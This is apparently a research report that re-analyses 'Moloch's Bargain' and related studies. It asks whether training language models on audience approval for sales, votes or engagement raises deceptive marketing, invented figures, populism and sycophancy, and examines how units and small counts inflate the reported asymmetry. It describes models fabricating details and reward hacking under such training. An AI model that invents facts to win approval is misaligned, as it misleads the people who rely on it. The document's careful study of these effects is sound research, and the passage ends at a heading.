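# Why small competitive gains can come with large rises in harmful AI behaviour

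## Competitive gains, harmful behaviour and how each is measured

Companies that build products on language models often train them further on an audience's reactions, such as which advert people clicked, which reply earned a thumbs-up, or which of two campaign statements a voter preferred. A training signal made from choices like these is an audience-approval signal. After training on it, the audience usually prefers the model's output somewhat more often. In several experiments, false or otherwise harmful output also became more common, and the percentage reported for the harm was sometimes many times the percentage reported for the gain.

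In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small open models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the social media task, one model gained 7.5 points of engagement while its disinformation rose by 188.6%. These two figures are not directly comparable because they have different units, even though the paper's abstract prints a percent sign after both. The 7.5 is a margin over a tie in a head-to-head contest, while the 188.6% is the relative increase in disinformation, which was rare to begin with. We can't tell whether harm really outgrew the gain, or why, without knowing how the model learned and what each number counts.

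### How a model learns from an audience

After its initial training on web text, a model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model that, prompted about the US president in 2006, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and calendar trivia. Developers first correct this with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. Preference fine-tuning comes next and doesn't require anyone to write an ideal answer. The model produces several answers, a judge indicates which is better, and training makes answers like that one more likely.

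The simplest version is rejection fine-tuning, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. The model writes several outputs for each prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer trains the model to imitate only the best. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, while El and Zou used two. For each news article, the model wrote two posts, and 20 simulated readers (the language model GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different characters) each picked the one they would "like". El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice and the reasoning the model had written before it. The model behind the headline figures also learned to predict what the readers had said about the two posts, which El and Zou call text feedback.

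Choosing between two posts limits how much one round of selection can increase a behaviour. If 2% of a model's posts contain an invented figure, about 4% of pairs contain at least one such post. Even if readers always preferred the invented figure, only about 4% of the posts in the resulting training set would contain one, and a model that copied that set perfectly would double its rate. In El and Zou's social media task, the rate nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The counts behind those percentages are small, so chance may have contributed, but the model seems to have learned something more general than the readers' taste in particular posts, perhaps a habit of writing in specifics.

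Repeated rounds lift the limit because each starts from a model that the previous one has already shifted. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chatbots. At each update, Meta rebuilt the set of selected replies from recent user traffic.

Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle. The model writes a batch of outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted model then writes the next batch. People are too slow to score every batch, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices.

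Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on click data in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They used past adverts for which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same image and targeting. In each pair of texts, they marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. The reward model learned from these pairs to give every text a score. Under the standard assumption, the gap between two scores determines how likely one text is to be preferred to the other. Equal scores give each text an even chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring text a chance of about 73%.

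The text-writing model then trained to maximise its score minus two deductions. One grew with the length of the text, because the model otherwise tended to write overly long adverts. The other grew with the KL divergence between the model and its starting version. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same text differ. Most training of this kind includes a KL deduction. Researchers also use KL divergence to gauge optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training has optimised for the reward.

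When the audience is a program, developers can do without a reward model. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model argued as prosecutor before a simulated juror, using historical cases from London's Old Bailey. The reward was how much the juror's stated probability of conviction rose over three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, and it did not depend on whether the prosecutor told the truth.

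### Why approval is a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that training increases in place of what people want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the proxy gap as r* − r̃, where r* is the true value of an output, which nobody can observe directly, and r̃ is the reward that training uses. The gap need not do harm while the reward still ranks outputs in the right order. If the reward ranks a worse output above a better one, training moves the model towards the worse one. When the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, the model is reward hacking, which means it scores well on the proxy in ways that defeat the proxy's purpose.

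The Facebook advert model was trained on a measure two steps removed from the purchases an advertiser wants. Purchases are too sparse to learn from, so Jiang and colleagues used clicks. The model could not show every draft to Facebook's users, so they trained it on predicted clicks. Readers presumably also want adverts to be accurate, but neither purchases nor clicks measure accuracy.

Any of these links can fail. Nie and colleagues report one chatbot version whose replies their reward model scored above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, against a usual range of 50 to 65%. With real users, engagement depth (how much people used the chatbot, among those who used it at all) fell by 2.9%. The new version gave replies that the reward model overrated, which was enough to hurt the company's own goal even without deception.

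Another weakness of approval is that the audience often cannot check whether a claim is true. El and Zou's simulated shoppers compared two sales pitches without seeing the product record, so an invented feature looked just like a real one. Approval need not favour dishonesty, since an audience may like candour or be good at spotting lies. Of the tactics that Wei and colleagues examined, misrepresentation and false information were among the most strongly associated with a shift in the juror's belief, but logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts. If both deception and logical appeals raise the reward, training can reinforce whichever the model finds more easily.

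### Units of gain and harm

The competitive gain is how much a model improves on the approval outcome it was trained for. El and Zou express it as an excess win rate. The trained model and its untrained version each write a message from the same material, and the simulated audience picks between them. The excess win rate is the trained model's share of the picks minus 50 percentage points, so +7.5 means the trained model wins 57.5% of the picks. The largest possible value is +50.

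Other studies use different units. Jiang and colleagues report the percentage change in click-through rate, and Wei and colleagues report how far a juror's belief moves on a scale from 0 to 1. Converting between any of these units requires further assumptions.

The harm rate is the share of outputs that a stated test flags as deceptive, false or otherwise harmful, and the base rate is the harm rate before training. How informative a harm rate is depends on the test. For the headline figure, El and Zou asked GPT-4o, a larger model, whether each post introduced numbers or quantitative claims that its source did not explicitly contain. This test would miss a post that slanted the story without adding a figure, and it would flag a harmless but unsourced number.

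Some studies count individual harms as well as the outputs that contain them, and the choice of measure can matter a good deal. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the number of fabricated claims per game rose from about one to more than six during training against a juror who was hard to convince. By the end, nearly every game contained at least one fabrication, so the share of games with a fabrication could hardly rise further.

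A rise in a rate can be measured in two ways. The absolute rise is the difference in percentage points, and the relative rise is that difference as a percentage of the starting value. Suppose a model writes 1,000 posts before training and 1,000 after, and the number of false ones goes from 10 to 30. The base rate is 1% and the new harm rate is 3%, so the absolute rise is 2 points and the relative rise is 200%. Someone who wanted to play down the rise could correctly say that the share of true posts fell from 99% to 97%, a relative fall of about 2%. If the number of false posts had instead gone from 400 to 420, the public would still see 20 more false posts and the absolute rise would still be 2 points, but the relative rise would be only 5%.

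Neither the absolute nor the relative rise is always the more honest figure to report. The absolute rise shows how many more people will meet a falsehood, which matters for the damage done today. The relative rise may better indicate how strongly training affects the behaviour, and so what further training could do. A rate that starts at 1% would reach 27% after three rounds of training if each round tripled it, but only 7% if each round added 2 points. Both patterns give 3% after the first round, so a single before-and-after measurement cannot distinguish them.

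A gain can also look large or small depending on whether it is reported in relative or absolute terms. The advert-writing model raised click-through rates by 6.7% in relative terms, which Jiang and colleagues translate as a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views. They argue that this is a substantial improvement for an advertiser, and on a platform of Facebook's size it may well be. A reader who sees a relative figure for one quantity and an absolute figure for another can tell very little about which changed more.

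### Three separate questions

Results like El and Zou's invite three claims that need different evidence.

**Does harm rise at all?** Finding out requires running the same test before and after training, on enough outputs to rule out chance. Harm does not always rise. The other model that El and Zou trained for the social media task also became more popular, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Some studies provide no evidence either way. The main outcomes in the Facebook trial were clicks, views, and the numbers of adverts and text variations, none of which would show whether an advert made a false claim.

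This report uses "the asymmetry" to mean a rise in harm that is larger than the competitive gain when both are measured on the same stated scale. A rise in harm can matter even if it is no larger than the gain. Percentage comparisons depend on the base rate, so changing the scale can shrink a large asymmetry or reverse it.

Training may produce a competitive gain and a harm without either causing the other, as when a model learns a livelier style that wins votes and also happens to include more invented detail. If the gain remains without the harm, a company can remove the harmful behaviour and lose little. Otherwise, honest competitors fall behind, and each firm has a reason to tolerate harmful behaviour it would rather avoid.

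In the headline case, flagged posts made up 4.79% of the trained model's output. A post that wins every vote has an excess win rate of 50 points, so even if every flagged post had won unanimously, together they could have supplied at most 2.4 points of the 7.5-point gain. Most of the gain must therefore have come from posts that passed the test, not from invented numbers. Some of the posts that passed may still have been misleading in ways the test did not cover.

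A stronger test is to penalise harmful behaviour during training and measure how much of the competitive gain remains. Wei and colleagues did this with their prosecutor, deducting 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned tactic it used. The penalty cut such tactics by more than half. Prosecutors trained with the penalty still moved the juror's belief about 26 to 27% further than before training, a smaller gain than when the reward depended only on the juror's belief.

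## Language models trained to win simulated customers, voters and readers

The best-known figures for a small gain alongside a large rise in harm come from El and Zou, two researchers at Stanford University. In their abstract, they report 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The 7.5-point gain on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. Their full tables show that harm usually rose after training but sometimes fell, and that some of the rises amount to a few texts in a thousand. Two of the abstract's three comparisons also pair a gain from one trained model with a harm from another.

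### The three contests

El and Zou used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts each for training and testing. El and Zou prompted the models to be both persuasive and accurate, for instance by requesting a social media post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

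GPT-4o-mini played 20 film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In each task, the characters chose between two messages that the model being trained had written from the same source text.

Both pitches in a sales contest therefore described the same product, so a pitch could win only by making that product sound more attractive. This may have encouraged fabrication. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI merchants hardly fabricated anything when they had a distinctive product, but fabricated far more when several of them listed the same one. El and Zou's sales task resembles the second case.

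The two training methods differ in how much of the audience's reaction they use. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the majority vote. If x is the source text, r the model's reasoning and m the winning message, the loss that training reduces is

L(rejection) = −log p(r, m | x)

Here p is the model's probability of writing r and m when given x. The loss is high when p is low, so training makes the winning text more likely. The formula does not depend on whether m is true.

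Text feedback keeps this loss and adds a second task, predicting the readers' comments t₁ to t₂₀ from the source text and both messages, m₁ and m₂:

L(text feedback) = L(rejection) − λ Σ log p(tₖ | x, m₁, m₂)

The weight λ sets how much the second task counts. A vote shows which message won, while the comments also show what the readers liked or disliked in each. The idea is that a model that can predict its readers' comments will be better at writing what they like.

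Once the models were trained, GPT-4o checked their messages for harm by answering yes-or-no questions, which El and Zou call probes. The same disinformation probe tested for unsourced figures in both election and social media messages. A populism probe tested for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", and an unsafe encouragement probe tested for posts that encouraged or glamorised dangerous or illegal acts.

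El and Zou based their misrepresentation probe for sales on the US law against deceptive trade practices. It checks whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises such practices. This wording is odd, because a pitch that invents a feature commits deception rather than recommending it. They evidently meant to include such pitches, since their example of a violation is a pitch for a watch case that claims a "silicone" material absent from the product description. Populism raises a different problem, because a populist slogan need not be false and many voters would not call it a harm.

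In one of El and Zou's examples from the social media task, the source article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The post written before training gave no death toll. The post written after rejection fine-tuning correctly gave 78 dead and 180 injured, but the one written after text feedback put the death toll at 80. They point out that small errors like this can feed panic and mistrust during a crisis. The likely explanation is that readers preferred posts with concrete figures, rather than the higher death toll itself, and that a model that writes more figures gets more of them wrong.

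### Gains and harm rates for each model

The gains below are excess win rates in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | +2.41 | +5.44 |
| Qwen | Text feedback | +0.52 | +3.04 | +7.51 |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | +4.16 | +2.82 |
| Llama | Text feedback | +5.93 | +4.87 | +2.43 |

Every trained model did at least slightly better than its untrained version, though Qwen barely improved at selling. Text feedback usually worked slightly better than the other training method. The harm rates are the percentages of messages that the probe flagged, averaged over three runs, with the relative change in brackets.

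| Harm | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
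| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
| Populism (elections) | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |

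Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In the other two, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell even as the posts became more popular, so the simulated readers were not rewarding invented numbers as such.

The two models started far apart on this measure, at 1.66% and 7.78%, but were close together after text feedback, at 4.79% and 5.53%. Perhaps training moved both towards a style the readers liked, in which about one post in twenty contains an unsupported number. That would raise the rate for a model whose posts had been sparse and lower it for one whose posts had been careless. This would explain why the same audience moved the two rates in opposite directions, though two models are little evidence for it.

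In sales, rejection fine-tuning gave Qwen almost no gain in success (0.08 points), while its misrepresentation rate rose by 57.1%. On a test set of 1,024 pitches, that increase amounts to about five more flagged pitches, few enough that chance could explain it. If the increase is real, it shows that harm can rise without a meaningful gain in sales.

The evidence for the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is weaker still. Llama's rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. In two of the three runs, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The whole rise comes from the third run, where the untrained model happened to score only 1.76%. This is not good evidence that training for sales made Llama more deceptive.

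The evidence for populism is stronger. Roughly a quarter of the campaign statements contained populist language before training, so the rates are based on hundreds of flagged texts. The rates rose by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points with both models and both methods. These increases are among the more dependable results in the paper, although they are some of the smaller percentages in the abstract. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is also hard to attribute to chance, since flagged posts rose from about 17 to about 49 in 1,024.

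### Two headline pairs that join different models

Each gain in the abstract and the harm "accompanying" it came from the same trained model only for social media, although a reader would assume this was true in every case. All three social media figures are for Qwen with text feedback. For sales, the 6.3-point gain is for Llama with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is for Llama with text feedback. The election figures differ in both model and method. The 4.9-point gain is for Llama with text feedback, and the 22.3% and 12.5% rises are for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

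Pairing each model's competitive gain with its own rise in harmful behaviour changes the sales result most. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points showed only 5.7% more misrepresentation, which would hardly illustrate a small gain accompanied by a large rise in harm. The model with 14.0% more misrepresentation gained 5.9 points. In elections, the model that gained 4.9 points had 26.2% more disinformation, which is worse than the abstract implies, and 8.5% more populism, which is better. Qwen had 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but gained only 2.4 points.

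So the mismatch doesn't consistently exaggerate the asymmetry, and nothing in the tables suggests that El and Zou chose it for effect. But because of it, readers can't use the abstract to compare gains with harms in sales or elections. ICML, a machine learning conference, lists the paper for 2026, and the revised abstract gives the same figures.

The AI newsletter *The Batch* published a fairer summary, *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, which gives actual rates for a single model, Qwen with text feedback, across all three tasks. In elections, for example, the model won 53% of choices while its disinformation rate rose from 5.7% to 7.23%. The pattern still appears in two of the three tasks, but it is much less startling in these figures.

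### A second simulated audience

Because twenty film characters are an unusual audience, El and Zou repeated the experiments with GPT-4o-mini playing audience members from demographic profiles. Each profile gave a randomly chosen age, sex, level of education, income and urban or rural home. A typical member was a 27-year-old man with little education and a low income who lived in a city.

This audience was easier to win over. With text feedback, the average gain was 7.4 points in sales, 6.0 in elections and 5.8 on social media, compared with 3.2, 4.0 and 5.0 with the film characters. In four of the five categories, harm rose less than with the film characters, or not at all, although it should have risen more if success depended on it. The table averages the relative changes over both models and both training methods.

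| Harm | Film characters | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism (elections) | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation (elections) | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation (social media) | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | +22.1% | −5.7% |

The rise in populism is again the most robust finding. It occurred for both models, with both methods and both audiences, and was larger with the audience that produced the larger election gains. Election disinformation rose by about a quarter in every comparison with the film characters, but on average it did not change with the other audience.

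El and Zou describe the second set of results as a significant increase in misaligned behaviour for most of the probes. The word "significant" is based on an unusual statistic. For each model and method, they divide the average change in harm by its standard deviation over three runs, then average the results. Three runs give a very rough standard deviation, and when the runs happen to agree closely, the division produces a huge number that dominates the average. The average change in election disinformation with the demographic audience was zero, yet it scores +2.36 on this measure, which looks like a clear rise. Nearly all of that score comes from one Qwen result, a 7.9% rise with a standard deviation of 0.8.

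The untrained models are a better guide to the noise. The writing prompts do not mention the audience, so changing the audience should not have changed the harm rates before training. Yet untrained Qwen's social media disinformation rate was 1.66% in the first set of experiments and 2.70% in the second, and untrained Llama's was 7.78% and then 5.86%. Unless El and Zou changed something else between the two sets, a rate can rise by 63% or fall by 25% without any training. The 28.9% fall for Llama, the exception among the trained models, is only slightly larger than that 25% fall.

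After text feedback, Qwen's disinformation rate rose with both audiences, but the size of the increase depends on which baseline one trusts. The final rate was 4.79% in both cases, and the increases of 188.6% and 77.4% differed only because the starting rates did. With rejection fine-tuning and the demographic audience, Qwen's rate fell by 11.9%.

Together the two audiences give eight trained models per task, enough for a crude look at whether bigger gains go with bigger harms. On social media they do, with a correlation of about +0.75 between the gain and the relative change in disinformation. In sales, the correlation between the gain and the change in misrepresentation is about −0.64, so the models that gained most tended to show smaller increases. Eight models are too few for either number to be precise, but the results hardly suggest that success and honesty trade off at the same rate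 across tasks. El and Zou show some of these relationships in a figure and call the cases in it "cherry-picked".

### Checks against human judgement

El and Zou checked the probes against human labels on 100 texts, 20 for each probe, half of them positive and half negative. The probe for social media disinformation matched the human labels on nine of the ten positive examples and nine of the ten negative ones. The misrepresentation probe matched them on eight positive examples and all ten negative ones. Most probes had an F1 score of about 0.9. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The unsafe encouragement probe scored lowest, at 0.75, because it matched the human labels on only six of its ten positive examples.

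These scores show that the probes measure roughly what their names suggest, but not that they are accurate enough for rates this low. In a real batch of posts, negatives outnumber positives by 20 to 1 or more, so wrongly flagging one negative in ten would by itself produce a rate well above the observed 1.66% or 4.79%. The true error rate is presumably far smaller, but ten negative examples are too few to distinguish 5% from 0.5%. Because the same probe classified the texts before and after training, consistent errors would partly cancel out. Errors that depend on style would not, because training changed the style.

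A later version of the paper adds a test of the sales gain on real people. El and Zou recruited 40 participants online and showed each about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one from a trained model and one from its untrained version, in random order. They asked participants which description would make them more likely to buy. After excluding two people who failed attention checks, they found that 520 of the remaining 925 choices (56.2%) favoured the trained model.

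That excess win rate of 6.2 points is about the same as Llama's with the simulated shoppers, which suggests that the models had not merely learned the quirks of GPT-4o-mini. The reported p-value, below 0.001, is too low because the calculation assumes that all 925 choices were independent, when they came from 38 people and concerned only 49 pairs. If choices about the same pair had a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard error would grow from 1.6 points to about 2.7. The excess would still be more than two standard errors, so the gain is probably real.

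The survey did not measure whether people preferred the misleading pitches to the honest ones, so it tested only one side of the trade-off between competitive gain and harm. It also did not cover elections or social media. People judged the models' output only after training, so the models did not learn from human choices.

El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini as a writer, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's system rejected the election task as unsafe. In sales, GPT-4o-mini gained 8.1 points with rejection fine-tuning and 6.4 with text feedback. On social media, it gained 1.7 points with rejection fine-tuning and lost 1.0 with text feedback, even though the same model played the film characters in its audience. The harm tables cover only Qwen and Llama, so the GPT-4o-mini results give no evidence on whether larger gains bring more deception.

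### From one model's training to a race between rivals

The paper's name comes from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which El and Zou cite. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice children, and Allen Ginsberg used him as a symbol of industrial civilisation in the poem *Howl*. Alexander used the name for situations in which competition forces everyone to give up something they value, an outcome nobody wanted. El and Zou define their version as "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment".

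"Moloch's Bargain" presents its results as a warning about markets. Firms have good reasons to train models for sales, votes and engagement, so the researchers expect rapid adoption, which they argue could set off a race to the bottom that present safeguards would not stop. They stress that harmful behaviour rose even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. This is a fair point about the limits of prompts, but the untrained models also sometimes broke the same instructions, and nothing in the training rewarded following them.

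El and Zou measured the effect of selecting for approval, but did not test whether rivals would drive one another further. During training, each model's messages competed only with its own other messages, and in the tests its opponent was a frozen earlier version that could not respond. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) adds that El and Zou's result leaves open whether models that compete over long periods, without any training for success, would behave in the same way. There is some reason to think they might. *Toolflation* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which AI merchants told to beat a rival claimed attributes that their products lacked, even when instructed to be honest.

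El and Zou also set the text-feedback models against the rejection fine-tuned ones, which gives some indication of what happens when both sides train. The text-feedback models led by an average of 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media, compared with 3.2, 4.0 and 5.0 against untrained opponents. Much of the benefit was therefore positional, meaning that it shrinks once rivals train too. Any extra disinformation would remain in both sides' texts. A close contest was to be expected because the two methods learn from the same kind of votes, but two competing firms might well buy similar data too.

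El and Zou say their work should be extended to audiences larger and more diverse than 20 simulated people, to other training algorithms and, above all, to training on real human feedback. Real users can look things up and may punish a seller they catch inventing features, which could weaken or reverse the effect. El and Zou write in the caption to their harm results that "the trends are not consistent across all probes". This describes the results better than the claim in their conclusion that small gains are "consistently paired with sharp increases in deception, disinformation, and harmful rhetoric".

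Retesting the result would take little computing. One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, and the full set of experiments took about 75 processor-hours. The closest later work, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), trained models to serve a company's interests instead of to win an audience's votes, so it does not repeat the experiment. Its models handled customer requests such as refunds, where an honest answer could cost the business money. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning in the business's favour changed the deception rate by 2 percentage points, which was not statistically clear. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, started with a deception rate of 21% and reached 23 to 25% after other kinds of training in the business's favour, with wide margins of error. Training the same model towards honesty lowered the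 rate to 17 or 18%.

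## How much of the disproportion comes from measurement

Part of the gap between the small gains and large harms that El and Zou report comes from the units they use. The estimates in this section are this report's own calculations from their tables. On a common scale, most of the harms grew no more than the gains. The main exception is Qwen's disinformation on social media, but almost half of its reported 188.6% rise would have appeared even if harm had only kept pace with the gain.

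### Small counts

The 188.6% rise (from about 17 flagged posts to 49) and Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation (from about 23 pitches to 27) are based on counts too small to justify giving percentages to a tenth of a percent. Allowing only for chance variation in what the models wrote, the 95% interval for the first rise runs from roughly 70% to 400%. For the second, it runs from a fall of about a third to a doubling.

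El and Zou give a standard deviation of only 2.1% for Qwen's final disinformation rate. But they got this by running the probe three times, and they seem to have trained each model only once. A second training run might have produced a different rate. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, one version complied with 73% of unsafe requests and another with 82%. Complying with unsafe requests is a different failing from inventing figures, but it would be surprising if the rate of invented figures varied much less between training runs.

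The choice of units affects the disproportion even more than chance does. The published figures give the harm as a relative rise and the gain as an excess win rate, and the harm figure is larger in 17 of the 20 comparisons. When both are measured in percentage points, the harm figure is larger in only three.

Comparing relative changes is biased towards finding a disproportionate rise in harm, because a harm rate of 1.66% could in principle rise sixtyfold, while a win rate that starts at 50% can at most double. Comparing percentage-point changes has the opposite bias, because a win rate near 50% moves more easily than a harm rate near zero.

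### A common scale

One way to compare the two changes is to treat both as movements of a bell curve. Suppose each post has a quality score, the scores follow a bell curve, and training moves the whole curve up by d standard deviations without changing its width. The trained model then beats its untrained version with probability

win rate = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because a contest compares two randomly drawn posts, and the difference between two draws varies more than either draw alone. A win rate of 57.5% gives d = 0.27.

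Suppose each post also has a harmfulness score, and the probe flags every post above a fixed threshold. When the probe flags 1.66% of posts, the threshold is 2.13 standard deviations above the average score, and when it flags 4.79%, the threshold is 1.67 above. The average has moved 0.46 standard deviations towards the threshold, which is 1.7 times as far as quality moved.

The bell curve thins out quickly at its edge, so a small shift multiplies the number of posts beyond a distant line. If the line is near the middle, plenty of posts are already past it and the same shift makes much less proportional difference. This is what a shift of 0.27 does to different base rates:

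| Harm rate before | Harm rate after | Relative rise | Absolute rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.24% | +140% | +0.14 points |
| 1% | 2.0% | +99% | +1.0 points |
| 5% | 8.5% | +69% | +3.5 points |
| 25% | 34.3% | +37% | +9.3 points |
| 50% | 60.6% | +21% | +10.6 points |

If Qwen's disinformation had moved as far as its popularity did, the rate would have gone from 1.66% to about 3.1%, a rise of 89%. The test set would then have had 32 flagged posts, up from 17. The actual increase was 32 posts, so about 15 of the additional posts would be expected with no asymmetry, and about 17 are beyond that.

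In sales, the asymmetry reverses for the model behind the 14.0% figure. Llama with text feedback gained 0.21 standard deviations in appeal and moved only 0.06 towards misrepresentation. Across all 20 comparisons, the verdict depends heavily on the scale:

| How the two changes are expressed | Comparisons in which harm rose more |
|---|---|
| As published | 17 of 20 |
| Relative rise for both | 14 of 20 |
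| Log-odds for both | 12 of 20 |
| Bell-curve standard deviations | 8 of 20 |
| Percentage points for both | 3 of 20 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a rate to its complement. Using them assumes that extreme cases thin out more slowly than they do under a bell curve, so tripling the rate of a rare event takes a larger shift. Log-odds therefore show more asymmetry than the bell curve does. The tables can't establish which assumption is closer to the truth.

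Eight cases remain on the bell-curve scale. Three are within 0.02 standard deviations of equal, so they hardly count, and three more depend on four or five extra messages. The last two are Qwen's social media disinformation under each training method.

Even these two depend on the starting point. The same untrained model scored 2.70% in the experiments with the second audience. From that baseline, a final rate of 4.79% is a shift of 0.26, almost exactly the size of the gain.

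The gain is uncertain too. Readers may choose partly at random, in which case a 57.5% win rate understates how much the posts improved. If this randomness had twice the variance of the posts' quality, the improvement would be 0.46 standard deviations and the asymmetry would disappear.

Simulated readers may also reward behaviour that real people resist. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares real and simulated customers at 595 points in sales conversations. After a seller pushed to close the deal, 18.9% of real customers resisted, against 10.7% of simulated ones. A model that learned to be pushy would therefore do better in such a simulation than with real customers, so its real gain would be smaller than the measured one and the disproportion larger. El and Zou's survey of human shoppers offers some reassurance about sales, but they have no equivalent for social media.

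### How far harm should move with reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a rule that predicts how much training on a reward changes any trait of a model's output. The paper applies the rule to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false.

They start from the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL deduction. The trained model's probability of writing an output is its old probability multiplied by exp(b × reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number b is the optimisation pressure. When b is small, the average of a trait g changes by

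change in g ≈ b × Cov(g, reward)

The covariance measures how much the trait and the reward rise and fall together across the untrained model's outputs. Biologists use a similar rule for traits that change when breeders select for a different trait.

For a harm that is either present or absent, the average of g is the harm rate p. Let D be the reward advantage of harmful outputs, meaning their average reward minus that of harmless outputs. The covariance is then p(1 − p)D, which gives

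absolute rise ≈ b × p(1 − p) × D

relative rise ≈ b × (1 − p) × D

When harm is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative rise is about bD and barely depends on the base rate. The absolute rise does shrink with the base rate, so a strong preference for harmful outputs can produce a large percentage increase but very few additional harmful outputs.

The same rule gives the gain. The covariance of the reward with itself is its variance, σ², so the average reward rises by bσ², or by bσ standard deviations. If G stands for that gain, then for a rare harm

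relative rise ≈ G × (D / σ)

The relative rise in harm therefore exceeds the gain in standard deviations if harmful outputs score more than one standard deviation above harmless ones, which is a demanding condition. But El and Zou measure the gain as an excess win rate, and a small gain of G standard deviations produces an excess win rate of only about 0.28G. In their units, harmful outputs need an advantage of just 0.28 standard deviations, which means winning about 58% of their contests with harmless ones. A mild preference among readers is enough to make harm appear to grow faster than success.

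If the harmfulness score and the reward follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, selection of this kind moves the harmfulness score by ρG, where G is the gain. A correlation is never more than 1, so harm can't rise by more than the gain on the bell-curve scale. Qwen's harm rose by 0.46 against a gain of 0.27, so the excess must have some other source, whether that is noise in the measurements, a distribution that isn't bell-shaped, or something in the training beyond favouring what readers liked.

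Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the rule predicts the direction of change. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several ordinary replies to each question. Stronger selection made the chosen replies more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

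This may be why Llama's disinformation fell while its popularity rose. Before training, Llama's posts with unsupported numbers might also have tended to be clumsily written in ways readers disliked, which would make the covariance negative. El and Zou could check this without training anything, by counting how often flagged posts won in the pairs the untrained model wrote.

### The most that two drafts can do

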